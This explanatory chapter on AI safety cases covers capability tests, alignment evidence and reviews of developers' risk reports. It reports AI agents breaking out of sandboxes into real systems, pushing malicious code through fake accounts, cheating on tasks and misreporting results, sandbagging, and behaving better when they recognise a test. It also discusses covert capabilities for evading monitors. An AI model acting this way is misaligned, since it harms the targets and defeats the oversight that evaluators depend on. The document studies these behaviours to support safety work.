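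Starting from scratch is also the harder engineering problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the methods they prefer had been tried only on specialised theories, short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. A developer writing a safety case now can adopt the idea of an independent, non-agentic check but can't cite a working Scientist AI as evidence.

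### The case against full autonomy

A developer can reject full autonomy without giving up agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and, higher still, whether to keep going. At the highest level, which the paper opposes developing, the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance.

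Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research, and sorted the benefits and risks by the human values at stake. For some values, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. A more autonomous agent can help people more, for example, but it can also replace them. Safety risks, by contrast, only grow as people give up control. An error that gives a chatbot user a wrong answer can make a simple agent choose the wrong tool, and can lead to a chain of errors in a longer task. A stranger's hidden instructions could make an agent leak private information, which criminals could then use to find more victims. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could also override the controls meant to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

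This argument concerns the direction of risk and includes no estimate of its size. Its line between fully and less autonomous systems is also hard to apply. The research agent writes and runs new code all day, so whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on whether its sandbox confines it. Seventeen months after the paper came out, OpenAI's supposedly confined agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer could therefore appear to pass this test with an agent whose sandbox doesn't confine it.

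Microsoft has taken a related position, which it calls "humanist superintelligence". In a November 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, described highly capable systems that work on particular problems, tend to specialise in one domain and stay within limits. He contrasted them with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Medical diagnosis was one of his main examples. The approach narrows the domain and restricts autonomy but still aims for superhuman ability. A reviewer would need to know what the limits are and who enforces them before accepting the approach as evidence in a safety case.

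### Would anyone build the safer system?

One kind of objection to these proposals is that a restricted system couldn't do the job or wouldn't stay safe. Another is that such a system might work, but companies wouldn't choose it. A developer can answer the first kind with evidence, but addressing the second may require rules that also bind its competitors.

The market argument is that companies have an incentive to build more autonomous agents. Suppose one company's agent finishes the duplicates experiment overnight, while a competitor's takes three days because it waits for approvals. If neither causes a visible accident, customers will see only the difference in speed, and the faster company will earn more to spend on its next model. Bengio accepts that the commercial incentive to build agents is huge, because replacing many jobs takes long-term planning and agency. Bengio and colleagues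 see global coordination as the only way out of such rivalry between companies or countries. They hope that a safe way of getting most of the benefits would make governments more willing to agree. That hope depends on Scientist AI being useful enough, which nobody has yet shown.

One objection to relying on a question-answering system is that anyone could turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that asks Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The research agent runs on the same loop, which takes very little code. Even a perfectly honest Predictor, asked for the plan most likely to finish a task, might accurately reply with one that includes avoiding shutdown. A developer therefore can't use the safety argument for the Predictor to show that a system built around it is safe.

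LawZero answers this objection by controlling access and putting the agency in code that people can inspect, with a guardrail checking each step. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest refusing questions about how agents behave, but this would also block useful questions, such as what an experienced researcher would try next. These protections might stop ordinary users from building an agent, but the system's owner could remove them, so the objection is also partly about incentives.

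OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026, *An Alien Mind*), thinks the strongest argument for building much more capable systems quickly, even if they are dangerous, is defence against other AI. He writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, which leaves a narrow window for securing critical ones. Later, defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection. If attackers use unrestricted agents, a defender who waits for a person to approve every response will be too slow.

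He also argues that alignment research has depended on general progress in AI. Training models on human ratings was key to the early assistants, and developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once they had models that reasoned in writing. A company that stopped at weaker models might never discover the methods needed to align stronger ones.

Both are mainly claims that weaker AI couldn't do the work. The defence argument also depends on incentives, since the threat comes from systems that other people choose to build. It is a strong argument for building capable AI but a weaker one for making it fully autonomous. Bengio and colleagues also need capable AI, because their guardrail has to be as capable as the agents it checks. For much defensive work, a model could find flaws and people could approve the repairs. An attack that lasts seconds is harder to handle this way, but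 a system that can only close connections and cancel passwords could respond by itself without being a generalist agent. Inventing new protections is the work least suited to a narrow system.

Pachocki warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

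A developer should record which restrictions it considered and why it rejected any of them. The record should separate restrictions that would stop the agent from doing the job from those that would only make it slower or harder to sell. For the duplicates experiment, the company could remove internet access, protect the original data and require approval for about ten steps, and the agent could still work overnight. The company couldn't stop the agent from writing code without ending the experiment, so the safety case still has to cover what that code might do.

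## Test whether the agent is able to cause the harm

The research agent's code can cause a catastrophe only if the agent is skilled enough to write code that dangerous. An inability argument claims that it isn't. If the argument is convincing, the developer doesn't have to predict what the agent would try or prove that someone would catch it. This makes inability the simplest argument for as long as it holds.

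### From a pathway to a test

The developer starts with a risk pathway and works out which abilities the agent would need. To run copies of itself outside the company, for instance, the research agent would have to escape its sandbox, take the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), rent or steal processors, and keep the copies going when something broke. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly divides its autonomy tests into basic precursor skills, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research.

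One missing ability blocks the pathway only if the agent can't get around it. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with credentials they had found online, so they didn't need to defeat its login system. Another copy of the agent, or a person, might also supply the missing ability.

Next, the developer builds harmless tasks that measure each ability, ideally tasks easier than those needed to cause the real harm. Failure on an easy task is much stronger evidence that the agent can't cause the harm than success is that it can, because an agent that succeeds may still face other obstacles.

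Poor grading can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks DNA manufacturers run on their orders. The automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would produce no working virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

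### Getting the model's best performance

A low score supports an inability argument only if the model couldn't have done better. Developers try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by removing its trained refusals, giving it tools and time, and letting it try repeatedly.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 5% of tries. A developer that tests it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An agent that can make 100 attempts in real use, and can tell when one has worked, would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

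The time and information a model gets also affect how well it does on a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, models design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Each model got two hours of computing in the first version, and 24 hours plus eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts in the second. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version, so a developer that ran only the first would have underestimated the model.

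The result also depends on who is using the model. Three chemistry experts rated the help Mythos 5.1 gave them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it 0. The 0 may reflect how that expert used the model more than what the model can do. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone", even for researchers who know these systems well.

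A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A milder form, in which the model refuses to cooperate, is already common. Refusals lowered the scores on several of Anthropic's biology tests, so the company ran those tests on an earlier version of the model without the safety training. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and it wasn't the one Anthropic released.

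A developer can look for sandbagging by training the model on the task and rewarding success, or by checking whether its scores fall below the trend only on dangerous subjects. thezvi expects developers to catch conscious sandbagging over time, but is less confident they would catch a model that simply puts less effort into some kinds of work. An inability argument therefore depends partly on the alignment argument, because the developer needs some reason to think the model was trying.

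### Comparing the score with a threshold

The developer then compares the result with its capability threshold for that harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but none of Anthropic's models, and the other had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the first group 25% on average and the second 63%, a ratio of about 2.5, which was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set.

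The model's measured result was below the threshold, but the 63% had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 even if the control group's score was exact. The trial therefore couldn't show which side of the threshold the model was on. Anthropic had already applied stronger protections to Opus 4, and it didn't repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the report.

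Finally, the developer needs a margin for the better prompts and tools that people will develop after the test. If an agent would need a score of 80 to cause a harm, and the developer expects new tools to add 15 points before the next review, the developer should stop relying on the agent's inability to cause that harm once the agent scores 65.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls a test saturated when models score close to 100% on it. A test stops supporting an inability argument before then, as soon as a model passes the threshold, because the argument depends on the model failing. The developer then has to build a harder test or find another kind of evidence. Anthropic was in this position in February.

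### The case that relied on 16 people

One of the four risks in the February report was that AI could automate research and development in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself, and speed it up so much that it upsets the balance of power or people lose control. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, couldn't do researchers' work.

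Anthropic used AI research as an early sign for the other fields, and compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher. This was a cautious choice, since a model that can't replace the most junior researcher can't replace the whole department. But Anthropic had difficulty showing that Opus 4.6 fell short of even an entry-level researcher.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | Support for inability |
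|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | Solved about 21 on average | Some |
| Internal tests of machine-learning work | At or near saturation on most tasks | None |
| Internal tests resembling the company's own research | Scored 0.613, above the threshold of 0.6 | None |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought it met the threshold, according to Anthropic | The main support |
| Pace of progress across models | Roughly steady for a year, with low confidence | Weak |

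The person who designed the tests chose the 0.6 threshold by judgement. The model passed it, but Anthropic still concluded that the model wasn't equivalent to an entry-level researcher. That conclusion may well have been right, but Anthropic had to rely mostly on the survey to support it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes the survey in detail. The crucial question was whether modest improvements to the software and tools around Opus 4.6 could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

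Eleven of the 16 people first chose the lowest answer, a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then changed to the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, although Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. This left 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one missing answer, which Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR expected the company to correct this.

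METR sorted its objections by severity. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion.

| METR's objection | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers every probability from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
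| AI could greatly speed up research without replacing all the researchers | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |

The survey itself shows the reason for the objection about wording. Its title included the higher safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs to that decision. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

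METR doubted the judgement of staff because of its own randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It especially doubted that people could estimate the upper limits of a model's abilities when they had hardly used it.

The objection about speed is the most fundamental, because it applies even if every answer was correct. Progress might accelerate enormously even if people still chose the direction, with AI running all the experiments and analysing the results. The survey's other answers suggest how this could happen. Anthropic reports that the same staff who said the model couldn't replace a junior colleague estimated that it had raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Doubling each person's output doesn't double the pace of research, which also depends on computing power.

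### What a sample of 16 can show

If 16 randomly chosen staff all say no, the formula for clean trials gives 95% confidence that fewer than 17% of all staff would say yes. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. In the first round, 5 out of 16 (31%) said yes, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because Anthropic chose participants to cover a mixture of roles, not at random, and colleagues who use the same model and talk to one another can all make the same mistake.

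METR was still right to call the sample size a minor issue, because a larger sample wouldn't have fixed the flaw in the question. The survey measured how many people thought replacement was more likely than not, but the developer needed to know how likely replacement was. If every employee at Anthropic had put the chance at 40%, a survey of the whole company would have produced the same unanimous result.

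Anthropic's form puts a 40% chance that a model can replace an entry-level researcher in the same category as a 1% chance, but the difference matters once there is a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with this ability would lead to a catastrophe one time in 1,000. A 40% chance that the model has the ability would then mean a one-in-2,500 chance of catastrophe. A 1% chance would mean one in 100,000, which is the limit used for the imaginary research agent.

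METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage. It also asked for more participants, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. These changes would improve the survey, though people who can't tell a 40% chance from a 20% chance may not be much better at recognizing a 1% chance.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

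Months of public use have produced good evidence about Opus 4.6, but that evidence came too late to support the decision to release it. A developer can't use this kind of evidence in a safety case for a new model unless it first gives the model to a small group and waits.

A limitation of the review itself is that Anthropic kept a general right to veto its publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

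### After the tests saturated

*Section 2*, a set of online notes on the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic was less confident in its judgement about automated research for this model than for any earlier one. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, which Anthropic attributed to the work of its human researchers.

By August, the most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In its new risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" as a result. The report covered Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

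A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress, which Anthropic takes to mean a sustained doubling of its pace.

For the first part, Anthropic built a test called CoBench, in which the model has to find the causes of problems that came up in Anthropic's own work and that staff had already solved. thezvi reports that Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. However, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, below the older Mythos Preview's 54.8%, even though Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. A test that ranks those two models in the wrong order may not track research ability closely enough for anyone to put much weight on Model 2's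 22-point shortfall.

For the second part, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning of the danger it has in mind, which is a year of progress equivalent to multiplying its computing power by between 1,000 and 10 billion. But a company can't confirm a sustained doubling until it has gone on for some time, so the warning may come too late. METR had asked for measures that would change sooner, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power. Many of the measures Anthropic does use are missing from the public version of its report, so outsiders can't check them.

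In September, Anthropic didn't run its older automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model every day. Staff found that the model often stated easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. These weaknesses matter in a researcher, and METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. But the main evidence was again the opinion of the company's own staff, which METR had criticised in February's survey.

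The comparison had also become less cautious. In February the question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. By September, Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". On thezvi's reading of the August report, substantial numbers of engineers now think AI could replace junior staff within several months. The gap between a junior researcher and the whole department used to be Anthropic's margin for error, and if these engineers are right, that margin is shrinking.

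Anthropic can make a simpler argument for its weaker models. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 5 in June because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test, and Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5. These comparisons save a lot of work, but an error about Mythos 5 would carry over to the other two models.

### When a developer can't rule the ability out

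In August, by contrast, Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, OpenAI's term for the most dangerous level. OpenAI was conceding that it couldn't make an inability argument, not that Astra had these capabilities. Any case that Astra was safe to release would therefore have to depend on restrictions, safeguards, oversight or the model's own behaviour.

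OpenAI and Anthropic both had inconclusive tests, but they treated the uncertainty differently. OpenAI acted as though Astra might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic continued to say that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research, while admitting that it was less sure. OpenAI's approach is the correct one, because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Anthropic had seen its models make research mistakes that a good scientist wouldn't make, which is better evidence than the absence of a passing score. Anthropic also takes the more cautious approach with known biological weapons, where it assumes its strongest models can help because it can't be confident that they can't.

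Hacking isn't one of the four risks in Anthropic's policy. ai.rud.is points out that hacking influenced more of the August report than any other subject, yet it has no chapter of its own and no threshold to judge a model against.

### Which harms inability still covers

How much a developer can still rely on inability depends on the harm.

| Harm | Evidence on the newest models | Can inability carry the case? |
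|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable | No |
| Helping a well-funded team make a new kind of weapon | No expert rated Mythos 5.1's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's | Only for the claim that it can't replace the specialist |
| Breaking into well-defended computer systems | Agents have done it, and OpenAI couldn't rule out the critical level for Astra | No |
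| Replacing a whole research staff | Mythos 5.1 still makes frequent errors of judgement in daily use | Yes, until the next strong model |
| Sabotaging work without anyone noticing | Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks | Less with each model |

Whether an agent can help develop new biological weapons is the hardest judgment to make. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give useful help to a team that already had good resources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift" such a team. Anthropic still placed the model below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

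Between February and August, the threshold changed from AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons to AI that, as The Next Web reports, can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. It would be hard to argue that Mythos 5 falls below the older threshold. The change is reasonable insofar as a shortage of experts may be what stops most attempts, and thezvi accepts AI substituting for them as the main scenario to worry about. But a model could also make a team much more dangerous without replacing its best scientist.

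Even on the new wording, the evidence is mixed. Experts found that Mythos 5.1 produced few original ideas, kept returning to the same design and overrated its plans. In a separate exercise, five biologists were each paired with a specialist in using AI. Each pair worked on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Independent graders couldn't reliably tell the experts' work from the non-experts', and the best of the non-experts beat one of the experts on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the task was defensive, but the threshold describes this kind of substitution of AI for human expertise.

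The argument that an agent is unable to cause harm no longer holds for hacking, either on tests or in practice. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times, using several models that had internet access and had their safeguards removed. ai.rud.is reports that in ten runs an agent acted against real targets. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account to make the change look approved. A developer could still argue that its agent isn't capable of the worst attacks, such as shutting down a country's power supply, but the developer would need tests at that level of difficulty. OpenAI evidently didn't have test results strong enough to support that argument for Astra.

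The case for the imaginary research agent included the claim that the agent couldn't keep copies of itself running outside the company. After the summer's break-ins, the developer shouldn't base that claim on a lack of hacking skill. Running a large model also takes its weights and a lot of processors, so the developer could test whether the agent can get both and keep them for weeks without anyone cutting it off. If the agent failed repeatedly, even with good tools and training for the task, the developer could still soundly argue that it is unable to cause harm this way.

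Before each test, the developer should decide which result would disprove its claim that the agent can't cause the harm, and what it would do then. Opus 4.6 passed a threshold its testers had set, and Anthropic decided afterwards that passing it didn't settle the question. thezvi argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular result shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model can usually find a reason to dismiss the result.

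## Judge whether the agent would try

An alignment argument claims that an agent would not try to cause a given harm even if it could. The imaginary research agent can access the safety tests of the company's next model and has the skill to change a result, so its developer has to argue that it would not try to do so.

The developer has to show that the agent has no hostile plan and won't take harmful shortcuts to complete a task, including in situations that training never covered. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently only trying to pass a test. An agent that fakes a result to finish on time would spoil a safety test as thoroughly as one that aimed to make the next model dangerous.

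### Goals and values

Pachocki distinguishes two meanings of "aligned" for an AI system. Goal alignment is whether the system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it, which includes working out what they meant and whose instructions come first. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone tries to mislead it.

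Suppose a researcher asks the agent to drop a failed safety test from a summary because it "confuses people". An agent with only goal alignment might do it, while one with value alignment would object, or at least mention the missing test. Pachocki admits that the boundary between the two is blurry, because serving a person's goals well requires some idea of the values behind them, but he thinks value alignment matters more in the long run.

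Pachocki describes two main ways to train for alignment and thinks each has a weakness. In the first, a grader, usually another AI system, scores the model's actions against written principles, and training rewards the actions that comply. This can work very well in the average case, but it is brittle because it depends on which situations the training covered and how well the model extends the lesson to others. His example is the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits that OpenAI had taught them in different settings.

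The second approach relies on what the model learned from its original training text. Developers add documents that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it has already learned to imitate. This can fail when further training rewards the model for achieving very hard objectives. The model can then learn motivated reasoning, bending well-meaning thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent incidents involving another company's model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment problems behind its own models' break-ins: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

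Both weaknesses appear in situations unlike those in training, and Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize to such situations. To argue that its agent is aligned, a developer therefore needs evidence about the trained agent, not just a good training method.

### Where the evidence comes from

Training records can reveal some faults before anyone uses the model. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists five ways that training could produce a misaligned model. Training might reward a bad behaviour directly, or reward a minor bad habit that grows into something worse. A developer can look for signs of both in the records, but the other three are harder to see there. A model may keep a habit from its original training text, which Anthropic believes is why Claude models resorted to blackmail in experiments. It may learn the wrong lesson from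 examples that each look harmless. Or it may already be misaligned and deliberately behave well during training.

Anthropic checks its training tasks for loopholes before training and monitors the model's attempts during it. It has found and fixed many faulty tasks, but it hasn't measured how many it misses. It knows that Mythos Preview trained on some faulty tasks. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company looked for tasks that might encourage power-seeking. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* explains that the previous model scored each task from 0 to 100, and that no task scored above 18, leaving aside a few where the scoring failed. This check would probably catch a task that openly rewarded seizing resources, but it would be less likely to catch a subtle incentive. Anthropic also had no precise definition of a task narrow enough to be safe.

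Behavioural tests are more direct. The developer puts the agent in a simulated situation where it could gain by misbehaving, and records what it does. The results show only how the agent behaves in the situations somebody thought to simulate.

A developer can also study the model's internals, the numerical activity inside the network as it works. This could reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic took some reassurance from such studies of its earlier models, but said it had done a limited amount of this work.

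Experience in use is a different kind of evidence, because the model faces real tasks from a huge number of people. Anthropic argued in February that people had used its earlier models widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of a consistent hidden goal, and that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor for that record to count as evidence about it too. The company added that it couldn't use this argument for every future model. In April it gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because that model was a bigger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been over their predecessors.

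The argument also assumes that somebody would have noticed the warning signs. In January 2026, during a hacking test, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. Anthropic published its case for Opus 4.6 the next month without knowing about this. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the incident only in August, after an earlier search based on roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious. The January incident shows that a developer can have evidence of misbehaviour in its own files for months without seeing it, though it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had a hidden goal.

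### What a clean test is worth

Passing a test is strong evidence of alignment only if a misaligned agent would probably fail it. Suppose the developer initially estimates a 5% chance that the research agent is misaligned. Suppose also that an aligned agent always passes the test and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time. Of 1,000 such agents, 950 would be aligned and would all pass, as would five of the 50 misaligned agents. If the agent passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 5 in 955, or about 0.5%.

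Now suppose a misaligned agent often recognizes the test, and this evaluation awareness lets it pass 90% of the time. Then 45 of the 50 misaligned agents pass, and the chance after a clean result is 45 in 995, or about 4.5%. The test has told the developer almost nothing. This is Bayes' rule, and with *q* as the chance that a misaligned agent passes, the calculation is:

chance of misalignment after a clean test = 0.05*q* / (0.05*q* + 0.95)

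The difference could determine whether the safety case holds. Suppose a misaligned research agent would cause a catastrophe one time in 1,000. With a 0.5% chance of misalignment, the risk of catastrophe is about one in 190,000, which is within the limit of one in 100,000. With a 4.5% chance, the risk is about one in 22,000, well over the limit.

More tests add little evidence if their results are correlated. Passing ten tests, each of which a misaligned agent would pass 90% of the time, would lower the 5% chance to about 1.8% if the results were independent. But an agent that recognizes one simulated office as a test will probably recognize the other nine, so the chance would stay close to 4.5%. The starting figure of 5% is also a guess. If it were 20%, even the good test would leave a 2.4% chance.

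Nobody knows the value of *q* for current models, but there is evidence that awareness affects what they do. The blogger peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). In some runs, peralice added a line at the start telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
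|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A tester who told Fable 5.2 it was being tested would have found only about a fifth of the cheating, so the newer model would have looked far more honest than it was. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In other tests, peralice at first mistook some of the model's cheating for grader errors because the model had misreported the numbers its code used.

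To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an investigator use tools that read the model's internal activity during a test. A judge then scores how far awareness of the test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether *q* is closer to 10% or 90%.

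This uncertainty already affects how experts interpret real results. Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. The institute and Anthropic agree that it was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If it came from awareness, it might disappear in deployment.

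An agent can also be more dangerous when it believes that nothing is real. In the four break-ins that Anthropic studied, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to real systems. Developers should therefore want an agent that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and should measure any difference by running the same task with and without cues that it is a test.

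### The case for Opus 4.6 and METR's review

Anthropic's February case for Opus 4.6 was mainly about "coherent" misaligned goals, meaning goals that the model would pursue consistently across many situations while hiding them. The company argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce such goals, that its tests had found no sign of them, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. The company also argued that limits on the model's secret reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring.

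Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. These models tended to admit to lying when pressed, and researchers needed intensive extra training to make one keep its goal secret. If secrecy is that hard to produce on purpose, it is less likely to appear by accident. But most of these models were much weaker than Opus 4.6, so secrecy may be easier to produce in it. Anthropic also admitted that its case was weaker for misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

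METR reviewed an unredacted version of this case in March and agreed with the rating. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the behavioural tests were. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the test results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there could be more. It therefore thought *q* in the calculation above might be higher than Anthropic assumed. METR recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

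METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. As with METR's later review of automated research, this evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### Anthropic's eight claims in August

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation, not of a whole model. As thezvi quotes the definition, a computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. The definition covers computations that nobody can observe, but excludes honest mistakes.

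Anthropic then classifies misalignment in two ways. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it probably exists, and *unknown* otherwise. It is *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Five of the eight claims address the three resulting kinds of risk.

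| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Would protections prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Each row's risk is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the share of that harm that protections would fail to prevent. The total covers only accidental misalignment that causes harm through the eight pathways Anthropic lists. Claim 7 is that the list is good enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from anyone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

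Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the methods Anthropic uses to examine and control them. The evidence is that they do badly on tests of their ability to reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave only when they can get away with it.

Most of the other claims depend on this one. Anthropic infers that known misalignment is mild partly because it has seen no sign of anything worse. It infers that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely because earlier models and tests would have revealed it. It expects protections to work because a model attempting serious harm would have to try many times, and Anthropic would notice at least once. If a model could hide its behaviour, a lack of evidence would do little to support any of these conclusions.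 According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance the model is severely misaligned, a 1% chance that this would lead to catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 10% chance that protections fail. The risk of catastrophe is then one in 100,000. If the model has strong covert capabilities, clean tests are less reassuring and protections are weaker, so the first figure might be 5% and the last 80%. That would raise the risk to one in 2,500, which is 40 times higher.

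thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so. His objection is that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test and hide them. Studies of the model's internals offer some reassurance on this point, but not enough to settle it. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its argument, alongside the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

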